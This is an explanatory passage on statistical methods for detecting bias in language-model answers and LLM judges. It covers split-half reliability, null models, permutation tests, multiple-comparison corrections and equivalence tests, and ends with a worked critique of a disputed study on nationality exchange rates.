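*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unreliable for weak judges. If both error rates are 45%, the denominator is 0.10, and a one-point error in the measured share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. Reusing error rates for several models also assumes that the judge is equally accurate about all of them, which is false if the judge is more lenient towards one model's style.

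### Opposite biases that cancel

Suppose a judge chooses between equally good candidates from two groups. In half of all contexts it picks the first group 70% of the time, and in the other half 30% of the time. It picks the first group 50% of the time on average, but in every context its rate is 20 percentage points away from even. A researcher who treated the contexts as interchangeable repeats would call these differences noise.

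The same thing happens with human employers. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent over 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 companies. On average, men and women were about equally likely to hear back. But after allowing for chance, the gap in their response rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, with some favouring men and others women.

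Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Prejudice and Volatility*, used this distinction to measure gender stereotypes about occupations. For each context, they calculated how far the model's probabilities for "male" and "female" differed from an even split. Prejudice is the absolute value of the average difference, and volatility is the average of the absolute differences minus the prejudice. On their scale, a probability of 0.70 for "male" is a difference of 0.4, and a probability of 0.30 is a difference of −0.4. The judge above would therefore have a prejudice of 0 and a volatility of 0.4, while a judge that always gave 0.70 would have a prejudice of 0.4 and a volatility of 0.

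In the 12 older models that Liu and colleagues tested, prejudice was much larger than volatility. But volatility counts variation only when the direction of the bias changes, so a model that gave "male" a probability of 0.95 in some contexts and 0.55 in others would have a volatility of zero.

If the direction of a bias depends on the context, subtracting a fixed amount can't remove it. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) tested whether irrelevant context merely shifts an underlying gender bias, and found that this explanation failed for 19% to 52% of template pairs.

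### Does the variation repeat?

Differences between contexts can also arise by chance. To check for this, a researcher can measure the lean in every context twice, using a separate batch of answers each time, and multiply the two measured leans. A real lean tends to have the same sign both times, which makes the product positive. Chance errors in one batch don't predict those in the other, so their products average zero. The average product therefore estimates the average squared size of the real leans.

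The table compares the judge that has opposite biases with one that tosses a coin. Each batch has 25 answers per context. The lean is the share of choices for the first group minus 0.50.

| Judge | Average lean | Variance of leans in one batch | Average product of two batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite biases | 0 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |

The square root of 0.040 is 0.20, the size of the real leans. The coin-tossing judge's leans vary too, but the variation doesn't repeat. Kline and colleagues used this method on applications sent in different waves and found a standard deviation of 2.9 points for the gender gap, so the companies' preferences were stable over time.

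In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of nonsense words before exam questions and found that the resulting shifts in accuracy mostly cancelled out across questions. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark rose by only 0.3 points, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.6 points, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance alone. The shifts in one half of the trials had a correlation of 0.62 with those in the other half. Different models' shifts were uncorrelated, so the affected questions weren't simply the ambiguous ones.

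Splitting the trials also guards against a selection error. If a researcher picks the questions with the largest drops and reports the drop from the same data, the result includes bad luck as well as real effects. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used one half of the trials to pick the questions and the other half to measure the drop.

The two batches should use different wordings, because a reaction to a shared wording would also repeat. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used three wordings. Seven models estimated the probability of an event, such as a report being true, and the probabilities needed to calculate it, such as that of the source being careful. Potash measured the gap between the direct and calculated answers in log-odds and separated the part that persisted across wordings from the part that did not.

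GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. The persistent part was 0.11 for GLM (95% interval 0 to 0.25) and 0.28 for Gemini (0.10 to 0.40), which suggests that averaging over wordings would help GLM more. This contrast is tentative because the intervals overlap. Gemini's gaps mostly differed from question to question, and its average lean was only −0.11.

### When Noise Fabricates Bias

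*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether typing errors and missing punctuation change how model judges measure social bias. The "noise" in the title is damage to the text, which is a perturbation rather than random variation in the judge's answers.

The researchers used 3,822 short responses by Llama 3.1 8B to 42 questions, each repeated with 91 pairs of names. In one question, two employees work a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the model has to say who lacked the stamina. A judge decides whether each response leans towards person A, person B or neither. They count A or B as a biased verdict and "neither" as neutral.

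The researchers damaged the responses in five ways: typing errors, informal spelling, missing punctuation and capitals, a colloquial version with particles such as "lah", and a combination of the first three. None of the rules added or removed content words. The researchers varied the intensity from 0.1 to 1 and consider 0.3 closest to real messages. At 0.3, the share of words altered ranged from 16% (punctuation) to 47% (the combination).

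Even on clean text, Llama chose B twice as often as A, while Gemma chose A slightly more often than B. Ryu and colleagues therefore compared each judge's verdict on a damaged response with its verdict on the clean version. The table shows how many verdicts changed at an intensity of 0.3.

| Judge | Typing errors: neutral to biased | Typing errors: biased to neutral | Combination: neutral to biased | Combination: biased to neutral |
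|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |

The paper's headline figure is Llama's ratio of 120 to 1, but that ratio is based on only two changes to neutral. Typing errors raised the share of responses that Llama judged biased from 44.7% to 50.9%. The rise was 2.4 percentage points for Qwen3, 0.6 for Gemma and 0.2 for GPT-5.4. For all the judges combined, changes to biased outnumbered changes to neutral for every kind and intensity of damage, though Llama and Qwen3 accounted for most of them.

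The direction of Llama's shift is well established. Each of three fresh random draws of the combined damage produced between 253 and 288 changes to biased and at most four to neutral. Changes to biased outnumbered changes to neutral on 41 of the 42 questions and tied with them on the other, so a few odd questions can't explain the result.

Unequal error rates describe the results for Llama and Qwen3 well, if any change from the verdict on the clean text counts as an error. Typing errors turned 11.4% of Llama's neutral verdicts into biased ones but only 0.1% of its biased verdicts into neutral ones. Ryu and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that a neutral verdict requires understanding the whole response, while one intact fragment can be enough to pick a side.

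Some of the asymmetry may arise because two of the three labels count as biased. If a judge replaced some of its verdicts with random picks, its share of biased verdicts would move towards two thirds. The researchers tested whether changes in the two directions were equally common, but given the judges' clean verdicts, random picks would produce about 2 to 2.6 changes to biased for every change to neutral. Gemma's 31 to 9 is close enough to that range for chance to explain the difference, while the ratios for Llama and Qwen3 are far above it.

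If Llama were picking at random, it would also switch verdicts between A and B about as often as it changed them to neutral. Under the combined damage, it switched 183 verdicts between A and B and changed none to neutral, so it was not picking at random. Of the 288 verdicts it changed from neutral to biased, 258 went to B, which it already favoured. A format bias towards B that grows when the text is hard to read would explain this, but Ryu and colleagues did not test for one by swapping the names between A and B.

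The study provides no evidence on whether opposing biases cancelled out across questions, because it did not record whether the person a judge picked was the one the stereotype targets. Its counts therefore do not distinguish shifts towards stereotypes on some questions from shifts against them on others.

Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the stability of verdicts, not their correctness. Some verdicts on the undamaged responses may have been wrong, in which case the damage could have led a judge to detect bias it had missed. They consider this unlikely because verdict changes increased with the damage and were most common in the least robust judges. They also did not have people check that the damaged responses kept their meaning. The responses were model-written, in English, with artificial errors, so the size of the effect on real messages is unknown.

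GPT-5.4's results need one more control, because some of the 1.7% of its verdicts that changed under typing errors might have changed without them. The three open judges always chose the most likely token, which leaves little sampling noise. The paper doesn't report whether GPT-5.4 did the same, and it doesn't report a second run on the clean text, which would show how often GPT-5.4's verdicts change by chance.

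## Comparing the answers with a null model

Every measurement of bias needs a reference point, and a null model supplies one by describing explicitly how the answers would look without the suspected bias. The researcher picks a statistic, such as the number of A's, and works out how it would vary under the null model. The p-value is the probability, under that model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. By convention, researchers reject the null model if the p-value is below 0.05.

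A badly chosen null model can make knowledge look like bias. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models that predict the better of two research ideas have a recency bias, and all but one did. The paper treats this as something the models had learned about scientific progress. A null model with no recency effect describes a good forecaster only if old and new ideas succeed equally often.

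### 61 out of 100

Suppose a model chooses option X over option Y in 61 of 100 calls. The simplest null model is uniform guessing, where every option has the same probability. With two options, uniform guessing gives a split at least as uneven as 61 to 39 about 3.5% of the time. A researcher who used only this null model would report a significant preference for X.

A slightly stronger null model is a responder that ignores the content and looks only at position. If X comes first in m of n calls, and the responder picks the first slot with probability f, then

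expected choices of X = m × f + (n − m) × (1 − f)

If X came first in 80 of the 100 calls and f is 0.65, the responder would choose X 59 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so 61 is an ordinary result. If X came first in exactly 50 calls, the expected number would be 50 for any value of f, so position could not explain the lean toward X.

The researcher should estimate f from other questions or from calls with a balanced order, because in the unbalanced calls a real preference for X could be mistaken for a position habit.

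### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test builds the null model from the data by shuffling the labels that mark which condition each answer came from. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) used one in *PowerBench* to test whether models refuse requests more often in some languages than in others. They wrote 768 requests, most of them for help with gaining power or taking it from someone, and sent them to 24 models in eight languages.

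For each model, the statistic was the range, meaning the refusal rate in the most-refused language minus the rate in the least-refused one. An unbiased model would also have a positive range, because some language always comes out on top by chance. The test shows how large a range to expect from chance alone:

1. Calculate the range from the real verdicts.
2. Within each request, reassign the model's eight verdicts to the eight languages at random.
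3. Calculate the range again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (5,000 in this study).
5. Find the share of shuffles with a range at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

Many researchers count the real data as one more shuffle, as *The Granularity Axis* (2026) does:

p = (1 + shuffles at least as extreme) / (1 + all shuffles)

This prevents a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify.

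Martorell and colleagues found large language effects within individual models. The effects differed from model to model and mostly cancelled in the average.

The method relies on exchangeability. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) explains that if the condition makes no difference, every rearrangement of the answers must be as likely as the real one. Shuffling within each request preserves how often the model refused that request. Shuffling across requests would add the differences between requests to the null range, which could hide a real language effect.

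With only two conditions, the test reduces to counting changed verdicts. Suppose a model refuses 12 of 100 requests only in Hindi and 4 only in English, and gives the same verdict in both languages on the other 84. Shuffling does not affect those 84, and it makes each of the other 16 equally likely to be a refusal only in Hindi or only in English. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 occurs 7.7% of the time, so this threefold difference is not significant at the 5% level.

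Martorell and colleagues summarise such splits as (b − c) / (b + c), where b and c are the two counts. Here it is 8/16, or 0.5. When models may lean in opposite directions, the researchers average the absolute values, but chance makes these averages positive even for unbiased models. An unbiased model would average 0.20 with 16 changes and 0.375 with four, so the researchers subtract the value expected by chance from each model's result.

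The researchers checked this correction on a comparison that should show no systematic bias. Each request involved a user from one country and an affected party from another, and they swapped the two nationalities. In one set of requests, both countries were neutral between the US and China and varied from request to request, so there was no consistent direction for a model to favour. The corrected measure for this set was −0.004, close to the expected zero.

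### An unbiased responder that reacts to wording

The fair coin also assumes that the 100 calls are independent. Suppose the researcher in fact used ten wordings with ten calls each, and two answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the average:

design effect = 1 + (calls per wording − 1) × correlation

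This gives 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 100 calls are therefore worth about 100 / 3.7, or 27, independent ones.

| Null model | Effective sample | Standard error | Distance of 0.61 from 0.50 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100 | 0.050 | 2.2 standard errors | 0.035 |
| Unbiased, but reacts to wording | 27 | 0.096 | 1.1 standard errors | 0.25 |

The responder in the bottom row has no overall preference, but the share of times it chooses X varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.27. It might choose X 77% of the time under one wording and 23% under another. This responder would produce a split at least as uneven as 61 to 39 about a quarter of the time, so the data are no longer enough to tell a lean from no lean.

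A researcher can reach a similar result without assuming a correlation. Suppose the ten wordings produced 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 2 choices of X, a total of 61. Their differences from five, the even split, add up to 11. If the model has no overall preference, and its reactions to wording are equally likely to go either way, then each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs, 320 give a total of at least 11 or at most −11, so the p-value is 0.31.

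This permutation test flips all the answers to a wording together. Flipping single calls would break up the agreement within each wording, and the null model would again treat each call as a fair coin flip. In the earlier design with a hundred wordings and one call each, 61 choices of X would be significant.

### Models with and without a bias term

When several things could explain why the answers lean one way, a researcher can fit two nested statistical models to them. The smaller one is the null model, and the larger one adds a single term to it for the suspected bias. The researcher then tests whether the extra term improves the fit by more than chance would.

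*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) uses this design for judges that compare answers in different languages. A judge might favour a language only because it has seen more text in it. The paper measures familiarity by perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. Its smaller model predicts the judge's preferences from perplexity, and the larger one adds a term for each pair of languages. The test statistic is

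F = [(R²_full − R²_small) / (k_full − k_small)] / [(1 − R²_full) / (N − k_full)]

where R² is the share of variation that a model explains, k is its number of coefficients, and N is the number of comparisons. Suppose that N is 500, and that five language terms raise k from 3 to 8 and R² from 0.20 to 0.23. F is then (0.03 / 5) / (0.77 / 492), or 3.8. Chance would produce an F above 2.2 only 5% of the time, so language matters even after allowing for familiarity. But the language terms explain only 3% of the variation, and with enough data even 0.1% would be significant.

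Rankings of AI systems can include bias terms in the same way. Many leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system an ability score and predicts who wins a comparison from the difference between two scores. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, extended it:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B + β × length difference)

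Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), θ is ability, and γ is the advantage answer A gets from coming first. The λ terms are the judge's affinity for each system, and β is the effect of length. The researchers fitted the model to GPT-4's judgments of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. The last column of the table gives each estimate as a chance of winning against an equally able system.

| Term | Estimate | Chance of winning |
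|---|---|---|
| Coming first | −0.165 | 46% |
| Answer longer by one standard deviation | 0.163 | 54% |
| Same company as the judge | 0.411 | 60% |

The corrected ranking disagreed with an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking on about one in ten pairs of systems. Position affected the ranking because the design was unbalanced. For example, claude-v1 appeared second much more often than first.

The length effect has a 95% interval of 0.058 to 0.268, which excludes zero. The printed interval for the position effect, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because an interval centred on the estimate would end at −0.076.

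The same-company effect has no uncertainty interval and is hard to interpret. If GPT-4 was the only judge, a bonus for OpenAI's systems and a real advantage in quality would raise the same win rates, and more comparisons by GPT-4 could not separate the two. Distinguishing favouritism from quality requires judges from several companies to grade the same answers. Katoch and colleagues also report that systems from the judge's own company gained the most from the correction, whereas removing a bonus should have lowered their scores.

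### The census survey

Uniform guessing sometimes fits a model's answers closely. Researchers have compared models' survey answers with those of human groups to learn whose views the models reflect. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that a model could appear to match particular groups without reflecting any views.

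The researchers gave 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions covered basic facts such as sex, income and health insurance. The researchers read the probability each model gave to each answer letter and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

People's answers were spread far more evenly on some questions than on others. They split almost equally on sex, but most people said they had not given birth in the past year. The base models, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, spread their answers about as evenly on one question as on the other. How evenly they did so depended mainly on model size.

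Much of this came from a preference for the letter A. For a question with k options,

A-bias = P(model chooses A, averaged over all orders of the options) − 1/k

Across all the orders, each option gets the letter A equally often, so a model that judged only content would choose A with an average probability of 1/k on a question with k options. The A-bias is how far a model's average probability of choosing A exceeds 1/k. For example, a model that chooses A 80% of the time on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.30. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

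Since A always came first, the formula combines a label bias with a position bias. In another experiment, on base models, the researchers randomised letters and positions separately. They found both biases on most questions, though the label bias was more common. They suspected that small models favoured A because it often begins an English sentence. When they replaced the letter B with I, which is even more common as a first word, the small models favoured I instead. Using letters with similar frequencies in English reduced the label bias somewhat but increased the position bias, much as symbols did in Brucks and Toubia's tests.

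Averaging over all orders of the options removed these biases, and the base models' answers became nearly uniform on every question, at every model size. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were not reliably closer to the census. GPT-4 resembled the human populations most, yet its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

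A model whose answers are nearly uniform can falsely appear to match a group of people whose answers are also close to evenly split. Suppose a model splits its answers 50 to 50 on a question, while one group splits 55 to 45 and another 80 to 20. The divergence between the model's answers and the group's, KL(model, group), is 0.005 for the first group and 0.223 for the second. The model seems to represent the first group far better, although random guessing would produce the same 50 to 50 split.

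The same pattern appeared in opinion surveys with thousands of questions. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to people who were politically moderate, had low incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups spread their answers across the options more evenly than any others in their demographic categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent poorly, spread theirs the least evenly in their categories. Any claim that a model resembles a group therefore needs an even split as a null model, and the model should come closer to the group than the even split does.

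Later models do not generally answer at random once the order is balanced. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* asked five models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which of two numbers or baby names they preferred. It showed each pair in both orders and used 50 wordings. All five chose the larger number in 70% to 79% of pairs, and all favoured names popular in 2020 over names popular in 1960. Some models still showed position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5 Mini.

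Unlike the census study, this one used pairs of names, which differ in ways that a model can favor or disfavor. For a census question about an unspecified person, a model has only general knowledge of the population to use.

### Is a coin the right null model?

A model with no preference may not answer at random. It might always choose the option labelled A, or the name that comes first in the alphabet. If the answers differ from fair coin flips, we can therefore conclude only that they follow some rule, which may not be a preference.

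The objection is correct, and it is a reason to use stronger null models. Balancing the order and the labels deals with rules based on either. To deal with rules based on the options themselves, *Bouba Beats Kiki* replaced the coin with a responder that is perfectly consistent but ranks the items without regard to the feature under test. The researchers ranked the items at random, chose the higher-ranked item in every pair, and recorded how often items with each feature won. They did this 25,000 times.

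With 200 pairs of numbers, a ranking unrelated to size would pick the larger number about 42% to 58% of the time in 95% of shuffles. The observed 70% to 79% is far outside that range, so neither random answers nor an arbitrary fixed ranking explains it. In their main significance tests, the researchers counted each pair only once, even though its result came from up to 100 calls.

The shuffled rankings cannot show which feature matters, because larger numbers also tend to have larger digit sums. The researchers therefore fitted a regression on all the features together and tested it on new pairs that differed, as far as possible, in only one feature. The predicted and observed win rates correlated at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names.

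If a model consistently chooses the larger number however the options are ordered or worded, it has a content bias by the definition used here. This holds even if, as a critic could argue, the model is indifferent between the options and chooses the larger number only to break ties. No null model can show whether the bias is also a preference in some deeper sense.

### Fifty-five chances to be wrong

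*Bouba Beats Kiki* also reports results for three of its random rankings, and six of the roughly 80 shares are starred as significant. One of these rankings favored names with soft, round sounds 58% of the time. According to the paper, the stars are corrected for 183 comparisons, which would require a share about 3.6 standard errors from 50%. But 58% of at most 200 pairs is no more than 2.3 standard errors away, so the stars in these columns are consistent with an ordinary 5% test without the correction. These results show how easily chance can look like a preference when a researcher tests many features.

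The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of options. Eleven options form 55 pairs, so if a model has no preference between any of them, testing each pair at the 5% level will produce 2.75 false alarms on average (55 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 94%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 55, or 0.0009. It limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Martorell and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with 0.05 × i / 55. The researcher then finds the last p-value that falls below its threshold and counts it and all those before it as findings.

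Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0024, 0.0035 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05. The procedure's thresholds for these five are 0.0009, 0.0018, 0.0027, 0.0036 and 0.0045, so it keeps the first four findings, while Bonferroni keeps only the first. A result of 61 out of 100, which has a p-value of 0.035, would fail under both methods if it were one of the 55 pairs.

Shuffling can show whether a correction works on real data. *Measured or Real?* (2026) shuffled the model names within each question of four benchmarks, so that no model was truly better than another. Its procedure flagged at least one pair of models as different in 5% to 7% of shuffles, consistent with the intended 5%.

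Picking the best of many results is also a multiple comparison. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs. The standard error under guessing is √(0.25 / 92), or 0.052, so this result is about 1.9 standard errors above chance, which is borderline significant before any correction for picking the best model.

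But Baig and colleagues plotted the results of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best of them would have done at least this well about 41% of the time. The 92 pairs also came from only 50 proposals, some of which appeared in as many as ten pairs, so the effective sample is smaller than 92. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it rose by a similar amount when the model scored proposals one at a time, which would be surprising if the model were guessing.

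Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. This implies a score of about 23% on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would score that low less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues attribute the weakness to the model overvaluing how well a proposal answers the question, a quality they had asked the human raters not to focus on. Eighteen pairs are thin evidence, but they suggest that an overall score near chance can reflect both skill and bias.

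### Testing for the absence of bias

Failing to reject the null model does not show that a language model is unbiased. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* makes this mistake when it reports that one model had no significant length bias, "confirming its robustness to idea length variation". A model with a large bias could produce the same result if it were tested on too few ideas.

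*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that an equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest bias that would matter in practice. The null model is that the bias is at least that large, and the test has to reject this for both directions of bias. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

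The table applies a margin of 5 percentage points, so the interval has to lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

| Choices of X | p-value against a coin | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 of 100 | 0.76 | 0.44 to 0.60 | Inconclusive |
| 61 of 100 | 0.035 | 0.53 to 0.69 | Some bias, perhaps a small one |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 0.00006 | 0.51 to 0.53 | A real bias, too small to matter |

The counts of 52 and 5,200 are the same share of their samples, but each test has opposite results for the two samples. The small sample is consistent with a fair coin but cannot rule out a 10-point bias. The large sample rules out both a fair coin and any bias as large as the margin.

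Proving equivalence takes a lot of data. If the true bias is zero, the number of independent answers needed for an 80% chance of success is

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × standard deviation / margin)²

With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a margin of 0.05, n is about 860. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282, which lowers n to about 620 and the chance of success to 60%. If the true bias is 3 points, only 2 points separate it from the margin, and n rises to nearly 3,900. With ten calls per wording and a correlation of 0.3, the researcher would have to multiply each value of n by 3.7.

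The margin has to come from outside the data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance for comparing eight top-scoring models, because the gap to the next group was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculated the smallest margin that each result would pass. It warns that these margins only rule out larger effects and do not establish equivalence, since any result passes if the margin is wide enough.

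*Relative Bias* (2025) measures the target model's distance from the average of a group of baseline models and sets the margin as a multiple of the group's spread. This can show that a model is unusual, but it would not reveal a bias that all the models share. The margin also widens as the baseline models disagree more, so the test allows more bias in the target model.

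## A disputed case: do models value lives differently by nationality?

In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's answers implied a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They derived the figure from the forced choices between outcomes described earlier, which they gave to 23 models. Critics have since changed the answer options, the wording and the setting, and some of these changes reduced or eliminated the inequality.

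The dispute mixes three separate claims: that a model's answers are not random, that its ranking of nationalities is stable, and that the rate at which it trades lives of one nationality for another measures a value it would act on. A model can rank nationalities the same way every time without having a fixed rate between them. Even a rate that stays the same in every questionnaire may never affect the model's work.

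### From choices to an exchange rate

Most of the options in this experiment described a number of people from one country being saved from terminal illness. The team typically sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, averaged the results over both orders of the options, and fitted a random utility model of the kind described earlier. Under such a model, if two outcomes each have a spread of 1 and their average utilities differ by 1.15, GPT-4o should choose the one with the higher average 79% of the time.

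This produces one utility for saving 10 Japanese people and another for saving 100, but no rate between countries. To get a rate, the researchers fitted a curve to each country's utilities:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, b is the utility of saving one life, and the slope a is how strongly the number matters. The logarithm means that going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The researchers left out any group whose utilities fitted the curve poorly. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their curves give equal utility. If both curves have the same slope,

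exchange rate = exp((b₁ − b₂) / a)

Because the rate is calculated by dividing by the slope inside an exponential, it is very sensitive to how much numbers affect the model's answers. In the table, the gap between b₁ and b₂ stays at 1.15 and only the slope changes.

| Slope | Choices of the favoured country at equal numbers | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 79% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 0.50 | 79% | 10 to 1 |
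| 0.25 | 79% | 99 to 1 |

A moderate preference for people from one country can produce a rate of 99 to 1 if the model largely ignores how many people each option saves, so such a rate doesn't necessarily show contempt for the other country's people.

If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on the number of lives. Suppose the slope is 0.5 for the favoured country and 0.6 for the other, with the same gap of 1.15. One life from the favoured country then counts as much as 6.8 from the other, but 1,000 lives count as much as only about 2,150, or 2.2 each. The team combined comparisons in both directions into a single rate, so any such change would not be visible in it.

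### The case against chance

There is strong evidence that the answers are not random. Guessing would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. The fitted utilities barely changed with temperature, with correlations above 0.99. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they also correlated highly across seven languages, several phrasings of the question, different option labels, and added typing errors. Random utilities on the same scale, generated as a null model, did not correlate with the real ones this way.

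Simple statistical models could also predict the utilities from the language models' internal states, more accurately for larger models. Larger models from different companies agreed more with each other. In an online discussion of the paper, the first author, Mantas Mazeika, added that repeated runs gave nearly identical exchange rates.

The correlations are weaker evidence that the ranking of nationalities is stable. The team's general list of outcomes runs from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and any sensible model will rank those two the same way in every language. If 95% of the variance in utility lay between different kinds of outcome and 5% within each kind, the overall correlation would still be about 0.95 even if every change of wording completely reshuffled the order within each kind. Testing whether the ranking of nationalities is stable therefore requires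 comparing the nationalities alone.

### Offering a neutral answer

Khan and colleagues suspected that the hierarchy depended on forcing a choice. They took the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis and asked GPT-4o about all 55 pairs, in both directions and three times each, on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the midpoint, a hierarchy returned. They concluded that models largely construct such preferences in response to how they are asked.

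They averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so their forced-choice result reproduces the existence of a hierarchy but not the ten-to-one rate.

Mazeika's team had already answered a similar objection in the online discussion. They wrote that forced choices are standard in behavioural economics and that a random utility model correctly records an indifferent respondent as indifferent. This is a good reply to the charge that forcing a choice creates a preference where none existed. If GPT-4o had been indifferent and answered at random or always with the same letter, its choices would have split evenly on average. They didn't, so it must at least have used a rule that depended on the countries.

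But the reply doesn't show that the preference is large. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may choose tea every time they have to pick, and say "either" when they don't. A small but consistent preference would explain both the neutral answers and the hierarchy.

### Is "no preference" a trained reply?

The neutral answers could also be a stock response. Developers generally train models to treat people equally, and Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's population if asked outright. On this view, the midpoint lets the model avoid showing a preference that the forced choice reveals.

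Asking about unequal numbers of lives could help tell these explanations apart. Someone who values all lives equally has no preference between saving one American and saving one Nigerian, but should prefer saving 1,000 Americans to saving one Nigerian. A model that answered "No preference" in the second case too would be reacting to the topic rather than weighing the lives.

A finer version of this test could measure a hidden preference by raising the number on one side until the model left the midpoint, then doing the same on the other side. Suppose GPT-4o starts to choose the Americans when there are five of them against one Nigerian, but starts to choose the Nigerians when there are two of them against one American. If the two curves have the same slope and the model needs the same advantage in utility to leave the midpoint each time, the hidden rate is √(5/2), or about 1.6 American lives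 to one Nigerian life. An unbiased model would leave the midpoint at the same ratio in both directions.

Even a trained reply is evidence of how a model behaves. If a model declines to rank nationalities whenever it can, the hierarchy will matter mainly in applications that force it to choose.

### Spelling out who dies

Another objection is that GPT-4o was answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. The prompt asked which of two "observations about the state of the world" the model would prefer, such as 600 Christians being saved or 500 Muslims being saved. It did not say what happened to the other group. The blogger nostalgebraist, who reran the experiment with the team's code and posted the results on LessWrong, argued that a model could read this as asking which piece of news is more welcome.

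To remove the ambiguity, nostalgebraist reworded each option to state who would die as well as who would be saved. The first option became 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims dead, and the second became 500 Muslims saved and 600 Christians dead. The table shows GPT-4o's exchange rates under both wordings. The rates for American lives per Nigerian life and Christian lives per Muslim life follow from the other rates.

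| Exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | 12 | 2.0 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Christian lives per Muslim life | 9 | 1.8 |

The groups are in the same order in both columns, but the rates differ greatly in size. Among nationalities, Nigerians are above Japanese people, and Americans are last. Among religious groups, Muslims are above atheists, and Christians are last. Nostalgebraist was not sure that a rate of 1.4 could be distinguished from 1, given the noise in the estimates.

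Under the exchange-rate formula, a fall in the American–Japanese rate from 6.2 to 1.7 means that the gap between the countries, divided by the slope, became about three and a half times smaller. The gap may have shrunk because nationality had less effect on GPT-4o's choices once the deaths were explicit. The slope may also have grown because the numbers had more effect, since the new wording gives both numbers in both options. We can't tell from the rates alone which of these happened.

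Mazeika replied that the prompt was meant to compare two states of the world, as a reader might infer them from the news, and that the options were not meant to be mutually exclusive. A prompt that states the deaths describes different states of the world, so its utilities need not match those from the original prompt. Mazeika agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this.

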